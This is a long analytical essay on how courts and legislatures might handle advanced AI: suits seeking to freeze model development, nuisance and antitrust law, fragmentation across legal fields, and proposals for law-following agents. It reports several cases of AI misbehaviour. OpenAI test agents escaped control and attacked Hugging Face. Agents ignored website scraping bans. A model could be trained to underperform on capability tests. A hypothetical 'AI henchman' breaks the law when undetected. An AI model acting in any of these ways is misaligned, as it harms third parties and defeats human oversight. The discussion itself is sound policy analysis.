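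Florida relies heavily on OpenAI's own warnings. Its lawyers called this "a rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it", as quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026). Sam Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should train models only if there is an extremely strong case that people can keep control of them. His statement is useful evidence that the company knew of the danger. But OpenAI has asked for rules covering the whole industry, and it can consistently support those while opposing an order that would bind it alone.

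Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* identifies two further difficulties. The statute provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state", but OpenAI is based in San Francisco. OpenAI had also announced three days earlier that it had paused training its most capable models. The pause weakens the case for an emergency order, although OpenAI can end it whenever it is satisfied with its own safeguards. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

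Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their complaints are mostly about ChatGPT's effect on young and vulnerable users, but the states also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). Each state filed in its own courts. Federal courts can assign similar cases from around the country to one judge for pre-trial work, but state courts have no equivalent process for cases filed in different states, so OpenAI could face several incompatible orders. The eight suits are still at an early stage.

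California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance. In his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents one of at least 80 incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) clarifies that these were times OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the claims.

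California's nuisance claim seems stronger than the nonprofits' case because it rests partly on break-ins that have already happened. California still has to show that the break-ins affected a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers any computer connected to the internet, but the known victims are a fairly small number of organisations.

### What would the judge order?

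The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted once, the penalty would be at most $200,000 per defendant, or $400,000 for the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, which is a negligible amount for OpenAI.

The total could be much larger if the judge counted violations differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted each leaflet or other communication as a separate violation, and roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each survived the appeal. California also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, so it could ask for a similar count. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. But neither remedy would directly change how the company tests its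 models, and the nonprofits cannot collect penalties or damages under this law, so the injunction is nearly the only remedy open to them.

Courts sometimes stop a danger before it hurts anyone. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical waste site in the village of Wilsonville and remove the waste. The site lay above an abandoned coal mine, and experts had testified that the ground could sink and release the chemicals. Judges could not examine a future AI model the way they examined this site, which had a known owner and known contents, because the developer does not yet know what the model will be able to do.

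San Francisco judges have also issued sweeping orders against technology companies. In August 2020, three months after California sued Uber and Lyft, a judge there ordered the companies to stop classifying their drivers as independent contractors. An appeals court upheld the order that October. But a statute passed the year before had set out the test for who counts as an employee, whereas no California statute limits how capable an AI model may be.

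A judge who granted the nonprofits' freeze would have to supply that limit. People can be fined or jailed for disobeying an injunction, so it has to make clear what they must not do. It is unclear whether a model that writes better code than its predecessor but knows less biology is "more capable". A judge could choose a set of tests and forbid models that score higher on them, but a developer could train a model to do badly on those tests. A limit on training computation would be easier to check but would have the same weaknesses as the European and Californian thresholds.

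The word "current" would also cause problems. If it covers unreleased models, the judge would need confidential information about which models each laboratory had on the day of the order. If it doesn't, a company would have to shelve a finished model that it may already be using to find security flaws. Either way, the order would keep the leading defendant ahead of the other four, while developers outside the suit, including those in China, could overtake all five. The existence of other companies counted against standing in Hunt's case, and a judge in California would consider it when weighing the harm to the defendants against the benefit to the public.

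Florida's proposal avoids measuring capability by having an independent third party approve each model. But somebody would have to choose the third party and tell it what to look for. The eight other states propose testing whether a model is "aligned with human values", which is even harder to apply because people disagree about values and researchers cannot reliably measure a model's values.

Supervision is more familiar to judges, who often appoint experts for it. A 2002 judgment in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft set up a committee of three technical experts with access to the company's source code, and court oversight lasted until 2011. Meta's August 2026 settlement with state attorneys general over children's mental health provides for an independent auditor. An auditor can check fairly easily whether Meta has set a daily time limit on a teenager's account. Monitoring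 every training run at five AI companies would take a much larger staff, and the monitors would see each company's most valuable secrets.

Nobody has given a clear test for when the freeze should end. Phil Aroneanu, who runs one of the four nonprofits, wants it to last until the technology is "under control" and Americans have a say in its future, according to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. Hunt had been more precise, wanting OpenAI to carry out measures it had endorsed itself, such as devoting 20% of its computing resources to alignment and safety research, a figure a judge could have checked.

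Court supervision can last for many years if it has no clear end. Judge Harold Greene approved the break-up of the telephone company AT&T in 1982 and then spent more than a decade ruling on which new businesses the separated regional companies could enter. Congress replaced the arrangement in 1996.

A narrower order would be easier to write and enforce. A judge could require OpenAI to run its hacking tests only on machines that cannot reach the internet, and to keep its monitoring on throughout. An inspector could check both conditions. This order would address California's complaint about unsafe testing, but it would do almost nothing about the nonprofits' main fear, the development of more powerful models.

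### Lead paint and opioids

Lead paint and opioids, two products that harmed very large numbers of people, give some idea of what nuisance law can achieve.

Santa Clara County in California sued manufacturers of lead paint in 2000, and other local governments joined it. Old paint was still poisoning children, but nobody could tell which company had made the paint on a particular wall. After a trial in 2013, the judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for making homes safe. An appeals court upheld their liability in 2017 because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. However, the court limited the fund to houses built before 1951. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019, nineteen years after the case began.

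Rhode Island's highest court rejected a similar suit in 2008, partly because the manufacturers no longer controlled the paint when it hurt children. OpenAI could not easily use that defence for its test agents, which were running on its own systems. The California ruling's emphasis on what defendants knew would also count against AI companies, because they have published so many warnings.

In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards the state's response to the opioid crisis. The state's highest court reversed the decision in 2021. It refused to extend public nuisance law to the marketing of a lawful product and said such policy choices belonged to the legislature. Ohio's highest court ruled in 2024 that a state product liability statute barred nuisance claims against pharmacies, which undermined a $650 million judgment.

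Even so, drug companies, distributors and pharmacies agreed to pay more than $50 billion in opioid settlements nationwide. Johnson & Johnson also agreed to stay out of the opioid business for ten years, and the three largest distributors agreed to set up an independent clearinghouse to track suspicious orders. A state with a doubtful legal theory can thus win major concessions by negotiating, because defendants do not want to risk a trial. California's suit could therefore plausibly end in a settlement with new testing rules.

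These cases offer much less support for a freeze. They began after the harm was widespread and measurable in children's blood tests or overdose deaths. Federal regulators had banned household lead paint in 1978, so the court only had to decide who should pay for the clean-up.

### Should judges leave this to legislators?

The Oklahoma court's reason for caution applies with more force to AI. A judge hears from the parties, but a freeze would affect many people outside the courtroom, including patients who might benefit from new drugs and workers who might lose their jobs. Legislators can hear from all of them and raise taxes to compensate those who lose out. They can also weigh economic effects that a nuisance case is not designed to measure. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites an estimate that the AI industry attracted $366 billion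 in venture capital to California in 2026. Voters can also remove legislators, whereas one San Francisco judge would be setting policy for people around the world who use the five companies' products.

California courts have a doctrine that lets them abstain from an unfair competition case if deciding it would mean making complex economic policy, or if an injunction would be too burdensome to supervise and better remedies exist. An appeals court abstained on both grounds in 2007, when a plaintiff wanted a judge to enforce staffing levels in nursing homes. The AI companies will probably cite that decision.

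They can also point to SB 53. California's legislature considered catastrophic risk from frontier models in 2025 and chose to require published safety plans and incident reports. It did not cap what the models could do, and it left enforcement to the attorney general, so a private suit for a freeze looks like a way around both choices. The nonprofits can reply that SB 53 requires a safety plan but does not approve whatever a company builds. California's nuisance statute exempts only conduct that another statute expressly authorises, and SB 53 contains no such authorisation.

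Congress has not regulated frontier models. When OpenAI argued that AI was a question for the political branches, Hunt answered that those branches had done nothing. In September 2026, twenty-five attorneys general urged Congress to act. Three weeks later, the Kansas attorney general, Kris Kobach, sued OpenAI and said of federal legislation, "We are not going to hold our breath", according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

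A legislature can choose inaction as a policy. President Trump's December 2025 order said that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, and a legislator who agrees has a good reason to pass nothing. But inaction by Congress does not normally cancel state law. California's legislators wrote the laws on nuisance and unfair competition broadly, to cover wrongs nobody had foreseen, and a judge who applies them to AI is following the legislature's instructions, at least where people have already suffered harm.

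Legislators and voters can also overrule a judge who goes too far. In the Uber case, the appeals court upheld the injunction on October 22, 2020. Twelve days later, after a campaign on which Uber and other companies spent about $200 million, Californians voted to let them treat drivers as contractors. Congress could likewise lift a freeze on AI development, though it might take longer. But if a judge refused a freeze and a catastrophe followed, no later vote could undo it. A long freeze could also do irreversible harm, for instance to patients who died waiting for a treatment that AI would have helped to find.

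## Can separate fields of law respond to change across the whole economy?

A lawyer has to sue under a particular field of law rather than over change in general, and the choice of field determines which harms count, who can sue over them and what a court can order. For example, the nonprofits that want to freeze AI development fear for everyone's survival, but their lawyers had to present that fear as a complaint about unfair business practices.

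### Why the law has fields

Suppose a pharmacy chain buys its only rival in a town, dismisses 30 people and then loses its customers' records to hackers. A competition authority can challenge the purchase if it is likely to push up prices. The dismissed staff can claim any pay the chain still owes them, and the customers may have a claim under privacy law. But no court will decide whether the town is worse off overall, because no field of law covers that question.

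Some of these divisions date from medieval England, where a claimant had to buy a writ, a royal order for one type of complaint. Each type had its own procedure and remedy, and a claimant who chose the wrong writ could lose even with a good complaint. Parliament abolished the system in the nineteenth century, but many of its categories survived, and legislatures have since added fields such as competition, employment and privacy law.

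Specialisation has advantages. Judges who hear dismissal cases every week know what evidence to expect, and they can decide faster and more consistently than a judge who has to weigh every effect of a company's behaviour. The boundaries between fields also limit what judges can do. A competition court cannot break up a company over how it treats its staff. And a judge's mistake about copyright usually affects only copyright law.

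Fields of law often overlap without much trouble. A drunk driver who injures somebody can face both a prosecution and a claim for damages. Overlap causes more trouble when officials in different fields classify the same thing differently. Hopster and Maas give the example of cryptocurrency, which various regulators have treated as a currency, a security and a commodity. AI touches many more fields than cryptocurrency does.

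### Deepfakes, weapons and whack-a-mole

Liu and colleagues argued in 2020 that lawyers and legislators were dealing with AI problems one at a time, as each appeared. One of their examples is deepfakes, realistic fake videos and images made with AI. In 2019 Virginia banned pornographic deepfakes of people who had not consented, and California banned some deceptive recordings of election candidates. These laws dealt with the two uses that had alarmed the public most.

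Liu and colleagues have five objections to this way of working:

- Legislators respond to publicity, so they may neglect less striking problems, such as fake text.
- They treat symptoms. Crude editing can deceive people too, and a law about deepfakes does nothing about the general ease of spreading false information.
- Without a framework, nobody can tell in advance which problems are superficial and which call for deeper changes in the law.
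- Immediate practical problems crowd out indirect ones. Deepfakes may do most damage by making people distrust genuine recordings, which lets a politician caught on video claim that the video is fake.
- A law can treat a problem as solved while the technology keeps changing. Early detection software looked for faces that did not blink, and within months developers had made fake faces that did.

Legal research on autonomous machines is similarly divided. Specialists in the laws of war study autonomous weapons, while other lawyers study driverless cars. Both groups have to work out who is responsible for what a machine does, how to prevent chains of accidents, and whether to treat the machine as an object or as something closer to an agent. Liu and colleagues think lawyers would get more consistent answers by studying these problems together.

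The criticism is more convincing as advice to researchers than as advice to legislators. Virginia's law helps a woman whose face somebody has put into a pornographic video, while a theory about public trust in recordings would not. The EU's AI Act is more general and requires deepfakes to be labelled in advertising and politics alike, but a label would do very little for her. Consistency across fields can also be a mistake. A soldier may lawfully kill an enemy but a driver may not kill anyone, so the rules on responsibility for autonomous weapons and self-driving cars should probably differ.

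### From a new capability to a change in the law

Instead of the domain-by-domain approach, Liu and colleagues propose a model with two stages. The first is a "disruptive moment", when people realise that existing law no longer fits what a technology lets them do. This can happen after the technology is invented. Engineers may develop face recognition years before anyone thinks of searching every street camera with it, and more years may pass before a police force does so. Each of these steps can create new legal problems, so one invention can disrupt the law several times.

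The second stage is the response, which can take three forms. Drones can produce all three at once.

Legal development means adapting the law by ordinary legal methods. Legislators and courts can fill a gap, settle an uncertainty, correct a rule that covers too much or too little, or replace one that has become obsolete. With drones, for example, they have to decide who pays for crashes and where people may fly them. Most of the cases and statutes discussed so far are examples of legal development, including MacPherson's car and the EU's computing threshold.

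Legal displacement is when governments use the technology to do work that the law used to do. The mildest form is automation, such as when police use drones to watch for offences that officers once had to see for themselves. A more complete form makes the offence impossible. If a car cannot exceed the speed limit, its driver has no rule to obey or break and no ticket to contest before a judge.

Legal destruction means that attempts to regulate keep failing. Drones help gangs smuggle drugs past border guards, and if that became common enough, customs laws would lose much of their effect. Political deadlock can have a similar result. Liu and colleagues cite cyberweapons, where many experts thought a treaty was needed but governments had not agreed on one. In the most extreme case, so many people can evade the law that its general authority declines.

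The model helps explain why a successful reform may achieve little. Lawyers who focus on updating one set of rules may not notice that officials no longer rely on those rules, or that offenders can ignore them. Liu and colleagues warn that it is possible to "win the legal battle, but lose the regulatory war". They also expect separate reforms in different fields to diverge, which makes the legal system less able to cope with the next disruption.

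They acknowledge that the model does not identify the conditions that lead to one response instead of another, and that it has no test for recognising a disruptive moment while it is happening. They also leave open how each response changes people's behaviour afterwards.

Another weakness is that the model fits nearly any outcome. Action by legislators counts as development, and inaction counts as a return to the default, which may later become destruction. Nobody could therefore have used the model in May 2026 to predict that the US government would control a chatbot under an export law, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a forecast.

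### Public data, private data

Companies can also benefit when two fields cover the same thing. Solow-Niederman sets three conditions for doctrinal collapse: both fields must apply to the same thing, the boundary between them must have blurred, and their purposes must be impossible to reconcile.

Copyright and privacy law both apply to the data used in AI development. Copyright protects the incentive to create, whereas US privacy law mostly tries to give people control over information about themselves, typically by letting them read a company's privacy policy before deciding whether to use its service.

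An illustrator might post drawings of her children on a public website, with captions about their lives, and an AI company might copy the page to train a model. If she sues for copyright infringement, the company can argue that training on publicly available material is fair use, as two California judges have largely accepted. If she complains about privacy, the company can respond that American law gives little protection to information that people have made public. The fact that the page is public helps the company in both fields, but a court ruling on fair use never has to consider whether she has lost control of her children's stories.

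AI companies change their argument when someone asks to see the training data. In one lawsuit brought by authors, OpenAI called a GPT-4 dataset proprietary. In the New York Times' copyright case, OpenAI opposed disclosing its users' chats on privacy grounds, but a magistrate judge ordered it to produce 20 million of them with identifying details removed. Google has played down privacy when that helped its case. It told plaintiffs in another copyright case that they had no reason to withhold their email addresses, since they had already given them to Google when they signed up.

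These positions conflict less than they seem to. American trade secret law can protect a secret selection of public material, such as a chef's private list of the 500 best recipes on the internet. Also, most of the people whose chats OpenAI wanted to protect are not the people whose web pages it copied. Solow-Niederman accepts that the privacy concerns may be serious and that some readers will call these arguments good lawyering. But she objects that companies raise privacy only when it helps them, so the public cannot predict which rules will apply.

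Unlike an ordinary legal gap, this problem comes from too much law. Copyright claims can cost an AI company far more than privacy claims, so companies plan mainly around copyright. Solow-Niederman identifies two tactics. A company can "buy" data by paying a website for a licence to its users' posts, or it can "ask" its own users for permission in the terms of service. Stacy-Ann Elvy, who recommended the article on Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, points out that the users who wrote the posts have no part in the sale. Elvy also notes that only a few companies have enough users for the second tactic to work.

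Solow-Niederman suggests that judges adopt an "anti-switching" presumption, which would bar a party from making incompatible claims at different points in a lawsuit without a compelling reason. Judges could also openly weigh the purposes of copyright and privacy law. A California judge came close to doing this in a 2024 ruling on a lawsuit by the social network X against a company that had copied public posts. The judge held that federal copyright law overrode X's state-law claims, but added that the result might be different if X were protecting its users' privacy. A more ambitious remedy would be a stronger federal privacy law, so that companies could no longer treat privacy claims as less costly than copyright claims.

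The presumption would go a little further than existing law, which already lets American judges stop a party from contradicting a position it used to win an earlier case. Solow-Niederman's presumption would not require an earlier win, but it would apply only within a single lawsuit, so a company could still take one position against the illustrator and another against a newspaper. Judges would also have to separate real contradictions from apparent ones like the chef's list. Weighing the purposes of whole fields is riskier because, as Solow-Niederman concedes, it could lead judges to make policy.

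All this concerns the border between only two fields. If AI affects ten, there are 45 pairs in which something similar could happen.

### A lawsuit against slowing down

Antitrust law has already come into conflict with efforts to make AI safer. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to slow down and accept outside evaluations. According to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposals the same day.

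Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They say the companies made an illegal agreement to slow development, which would leave subscribers with worse products for their money. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to a July statement in which senior staff at several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort.

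The plaintiffs object to rivals restraining one another by private agreement. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard a case against a professional society that forbade its engineers to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to train weaker models would probably need a different defence, such as that the agreement made their products better.

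They may not need one if there was no agreement. Companies can hold the same opinion, and even act alike, without breaking the law. But a court can sometimes infer an agreement from public or semi-public messages. The Supreme Court did so in 1939, after a cinema manager sent eight film distributors the same letter, with all eight names on it, and they imposed the restrictions it proposed. Amodei's essay and the quick replies look a little like that exchange. But the distributors acted on the letter, and the subscribers would still have to show that the AI companies committed to something more definite than a shared concern.

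Amodei had foreseen the problem. The essay suggested that the government either mediate between the companies or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the companies did not need to wait for an exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published *AI & Antitrust*, in which antitrust experts answered a question about an exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

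Both sides of the waiver debate have a reasonable fear. Without some protection, a company that wants to slow down has to do it alone and risk losing customers to its rivals. But protection could also let four of the world's richest AI developers meet in private to discuss how quickly to improve their products, and they might find it profitable to improve them less. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that private agreements between such companies would make AI more dangerous.

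A waiver for conversations would also solve only part of the problem. Companies can probably already exchange research on how to detect a misbehaving model. A promise to delay the next model is more difficult, and a waiver limited to conversations might not cover it. Even if the Justice Department promised not to sue, private customers still could, so full protection would need a statute. Congress has passed one for emergencies, which the government used during the Covid pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment under official supervision.

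The subscribers' suit and the nonprofits' suit for a freeze are compatible in theory because each company could stop on its own, but the competitive pressure described in the July statement makes that difficult.

### Harm without a wrong

In those disputes somebody accuses a company of breaking the law, but a change in the economy can also hurt people when everyone obeys it. International Business Times reported in December 2026, in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter. That income includes everything earned from production, including profits and rents. The year was on course to be the first with an employee share below half since records began in 1929.

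US income is more than $30 trillion a year, so one percentage point is over $300 billion, or roughly $1,900 for each of about 160 million employees. Pay can rise even as employees' share of income falls, if profits rise faster. Still, employees as a group would have earned much more in 2026 if their share had stayed at its 2000 level of about 56% and total income had been the same.

The official figures record who receives income but not why, so they cannot be used to work out how much of the fall is due to AI. AI probably does not explain most of the long decline, because the share was already down to about 52% in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Economists have blamed the earlier fall on cheaper machinery, production moving abroad, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies.

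AI probably accounts for some of the more recent fall in employees' share of gross income, but not necessarily by replacing workers. Gross income includes an allowance for equipment wearing out, and data centres are full of expensive chips that lose their value quickly. Spending on AI can therefore reduce the employees' share even if nobody loses a job.

To see what the law could do, suppose AI did cause part of the fall. An insurer with 1,000 claims handlers starts using AI to settle claims and, over three years, doesn't replace 400 who leave. Its competitors do the same, and profits rise without anyone breaking the law.

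Employment law covers the relationship between an employer and its workers. A large American employer must usually give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and it may not choose whom to dismiss by race or age. European law requires employers to consult workers' representatives before large-scale dismissals. But this insurer dismissed no one. The people worst affected may be those who would have got the 400 jobs, and they never worked for the insurer.

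Competition law would apply if the insurers had agreed to hold down wages, or if a merger had left claims handlers with only one possible employer. High profits are not illegal in themselves. Competition law might even prevent a remedy. If the insurers agreed to protect their staff by automating no more than 50 jobs a year, they could face the same kind of lawsuit as the AI companies.

Copyright law might help some people whose work the model learned from, but not if the training was lawful. The claims handlers would be unlikely to benefit anyway, because employers normally own the copyright in reports their employees write for them. Even a large payment to novelists would not raise the employees' share, since royalties do not count as employees' pay.

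Tax law is the most promising of the four because a government can tax people who have done nothing wrong. It could tax the insurer's extra profit and use the money to support people who cannot find work. But American tax law may currently encourage companies to replace workers with machines that are no better. In 2020 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and software and equipment at about 5%. A judge who notices that the employees' share has fallen cannot correct this imbalance, because tax courts apply the rates that Congress has set.

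A lawyer in each field could therefore analyse the insurer's conduct correctly and find nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which automation causes unemployment but officials blame migration. New limits on migration might be valid law but do nothing about the cause. Officials who followed Liu and colleagues' model would at least check what was causing the unemployment before choosing a field of law, but they would get no guidance from it on what to do next.

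### Was this ever a job for the courts?

One reply is that people expect legislatures, rather than courts, to decide how a country divides its income. Legislatures created income tax, unemployment insurance and workers' compensation, and they can change several fields of law in one statute. On this view, finding no claim against the insurer is not a failure of legal analysis, because the analysis has correctly shown that no existing rule covers the problem, which is useful for legislators to know.

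This reply is right about the labour share. A judge who ordered the insurer to hire 400 people would have no standard for choosing that number and no way to treat its competitors equally. Voters also disagree about how to divide the gains from automation, and legal reasoning cannot settle that disagreement.

The reply is weaker once a dispute has reached a court, because judges generally cannot postpone a case until a legislature sets a policy. Since 1804, the French Civil Code has said that a judge who refuses to decide because the law is silent or unclear can face prosecution. American judges have to decide under existing law whether the AI companies' statements amounted to an agreement and whether training on books is lawful.

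Those decisions affect who gains from AI, even though the judges are not supposed to be deciding that. A fair-use ruling lets AI companies keep money that might otherwise go to authors and publishers. A ruling for the subscribers could make it harder for the companies to slow down. Each judge hears evidence relevant to one field, so the copyright judge will hear a lot about book sales and almost nothing about safety. Companies then invest based on the rulings, and a legislature that acts five years later has to deal with what they have built.

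Legislatures are also divided by field, more than the reply assumes. In the US House of Representatives, the Judiciary Committee handles copyright and competition law, Ways and Means handles tax, and Education and Workforce handles employment. Consumer privacy usually goes to Energy and Commerce. Congress can combine their work in one bill, and some reformers would create new institutions to do this. Unless that happens, a proposal to tax profits from automation and a proposal to let AI companies slow down together would start in different committees, and neither would be responsible for checking whether the two laws conflicted.

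## What if AI systems themselves become parties, litigants and lawmakers?

In the disputes described so far, people and organisations brought, defended and decided the claims. An AI agent may have caused the harm, but the defendant was the company that built or used it.

Lawyers assume that punishment deters, because a driver wants to keep a licence and a company's managers care about its profits. They assume that lawsuits take time and money, so most people drop small grievances and a country can manage with fairly few judges. They also assume that people write, interpret and enforce the rules, so a judge can ask what legislators meant and voters can remove them.

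In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) asks what happens to these assumptions if AI agents come to outperform people at most intellectual work. Kolt, who teaches law and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, expects such agents to be subject to law, to use it, and to make and enforce it.

### Three roles

Kolt's example of the first role is a start-up whose founder hands the work to AI agents. One agent does market research by scraping websites, many of which forbid this. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested existing agents with neutral instructions and found that they respected such prohibitions less than 5% of the time. Ignoring a website's terms is not always illegal, so the figure measures disregard for restrictions more than law-breaking.

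No court treats an AI agent itself as the wrongdoer. If the law did impose duties on agents, the standard of care in negligence would have to change. Courts ask what a reasonable person would have done, which is too lenient for an agent that can read ten thousand pages of safety records before it acts. One proposal is a "reasonable robot" standard, which would compare the agent with other competent machines. Punishment would be harder to adapt. A court could order someone to disable an agent or confiscate its assets, but Kolt doubts that this would deter a system whose motives may be unlike those of a person or a company. Such an order might also be impossible to enforce against an agent more capable than the people trying to stop it.

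In the second role, agents use contracts and courts. Most American states have long recognised contracts that computer programs make with each other unsupervised, but the parties are the people or companies behind the programs. The law on mistake would have to change if agents negotiated more freely. In 2017 a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault at a Singapore exchange. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing that the buyers had made an obvious mistake. A seller usually cannot enforce a bargain it knew the buyer had made by mistake, so Singapore's highest court had to decide whose knowledge counted. In 2020 it looked at what the programmer had known and ruled for the seller. That test works for a program that follows fixed instructions, but an AI agent may choose a price its programmer never considered. A court would then have to examine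 the agent's records or ask whether the price was obviously absurd.

AI agents cannot sue, because they are not legal persons. Kolt notes that they could get around this by asking humans to act for them, and that websites already let agents hire people for physical tasks.

AI systems have also begun to do the work of lawmakers. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed an ordinance written by ChatGPT on stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it told colleagues about ChatGPT's role only afterwards. The US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to draft regulations with AI, and some federal judges have used AI to research or draft opinions. AI drafting complicates the search for a statute's purpose. A judge who wants to know why the Porto Alegre ordinance contains a certain phrase can't learn much from the councillors, because they did not choose it. The problem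 is familiar, since legislators often vote on text that staff or lobbyists wrote, but those drafters had reasons that somebody could ask about.

Enforcement by AI would affect rules that legislators wrote assuming most offenders escape. Suppose a city catches one illegal parker in 100 and fines those it catches $100. The average fine per offence is $1. If AI agents watching cameras caught everyone, the average would rise to $100 without any change to the law. Kolt worries more that perfect enforcement would crush civil disobedience, and that people who want to challenge an unjust law might be punished before a court hears them. Perfect enforcement would require governments to trust agents with far more discretion than they do now.

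### More lawsuits, but more precedent?

AI can change how courts work without itself becoming a litigant, by making it cheaper for people to sue. For two decades, about 11% of non-prisoner civil cases in US federal courts involved people without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The growth came in areas such as consumer credit and civil rights, where a plaintiff mainly has to tell a clear story, and was essentially absent from patent and securities cases. Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints through a detector, which flagged AI-written text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

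These cases also produce more paperwork. By mid-2025, filings and orders in the first 180 days of self-represented cases were 158% above their pre-ChatGPT average. Shah and Levy cannot prove that AI caused the increase, because everyone got access to it at once, leaving no comparison group. But the share of cases that were self-represented had previously barely moved through a recession and several waves of litigation, so AI is the most likely explanation. Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, has called the surge an "existential" threat, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*.

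*Hyperlaw* (Thompson, 2026) argues that cheap legal work will make disputes harder to settle, which gives courts more chances to revise the law. Suppose a van breaks down and the buyer claims $10,000. The buyer sees a 70% chance of winning, while the seller thinks it is 50%. Before legal costs, the buyer expects to win $7,000 and the seller expects to lose $5,000, so a settlement can suit them both only if going to court would cost them more than $2,000 in total. Cheap legal work could bring the cost below that. The additional cases could ease the shortage of precedents about AI discussed earlier.

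| | Legal costs of $3,000 each | Legal costs of $500 each |
|---|---|---|
| Least the buyer will accept | $7,000 − $3,000 = $4,000 | $7,000 − $500 = $6,500 |
| Most the seller will pay | $5,000 + $3,000 = $8,000 | $5,000 + $500 = $5,500 |
| Result | Room to settle | Trial |

Thompson expects the effect to be strongest in tort law, where the parties usually have no contract. Liability rules for driverless cars might settle within a decade, whereas the rules for railways took several decades. In contract law, the direction of the effect is uncertain, because AI also helps lawyers write fuller contracts that prevent disputes.

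The evidence so far only weakly supports Thompson's mechanism. Baker Donelson's *The Rise of AI-Assisted Pro Se Employment Litigation* cites figures on self-represented federal employment cases that ended between 2023 and 2025. Defendants won more than 40 cases for every one they lost, and nearly half the cases ended on procedural grounds. A ruling that someone missed a deadline adds nothing to the law on hiring software. Trial rulings also don't bind other judges, and only Congress can create more federal judgeships. The mechanism may work better when both sides have lawyers, but Thompson acknowledges that courts could cancel it out by raising fees or tightening the rules on standing.

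If AI agents could one day file lawsuits on their own behalf, the number of lawsuits could grow much faster, but at $405 per federal filing, 10,000 of them would still cost about $4 million.

### Designing AI to obey the law

Punishment may not deter AI agents, but developers could build them to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law impose duties directly on agents and require developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders. An agent would become a "legal actor", with duties but no rights.

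O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this with an "AI henchman", which serves its user loyally and breaks the law whenever it expects to get away with it. Making the user liable would restrain a henchman only when somebody is likely to find out and sue. The danger is greatest in government, where immunity rules often protect officials from lawsuits. An official who wants to spy illegally on opponents now needs staff, and some of them may refuse or tell a journalist, which a henchman would not do. They therefore suggest that anyone deploying agents in government should first have to show that the agents follow the law.

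The law could impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons, as it already does with some other entities. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) points to Spanish law, which can treat an undivided inheritance as a taxpayer although it is not a legal person. The comparison is limited, however, because the heirs eventually pay the tax. Imposing duties on AI agents would also remove an obstacle to holding their users vicariously liable, since the agents could then commit legal wrongs.

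*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader research field that needs no change in the law. A developer can train an agent to act as though the rules for humans applied to it, for instance by not lying in an advertisement. The developer can also interpret its own instructions for the model using the methods judges use for unclear rules. Legal institutions can serve as models too. Under agency law, an employee who is unsure about an instruction sometimes has to ask, and a developer could design an AI agent to do the same. The main attraction is legitimacy, because democratic legislatures made the law, while a few companies write the documents that now shape AI behaviour.

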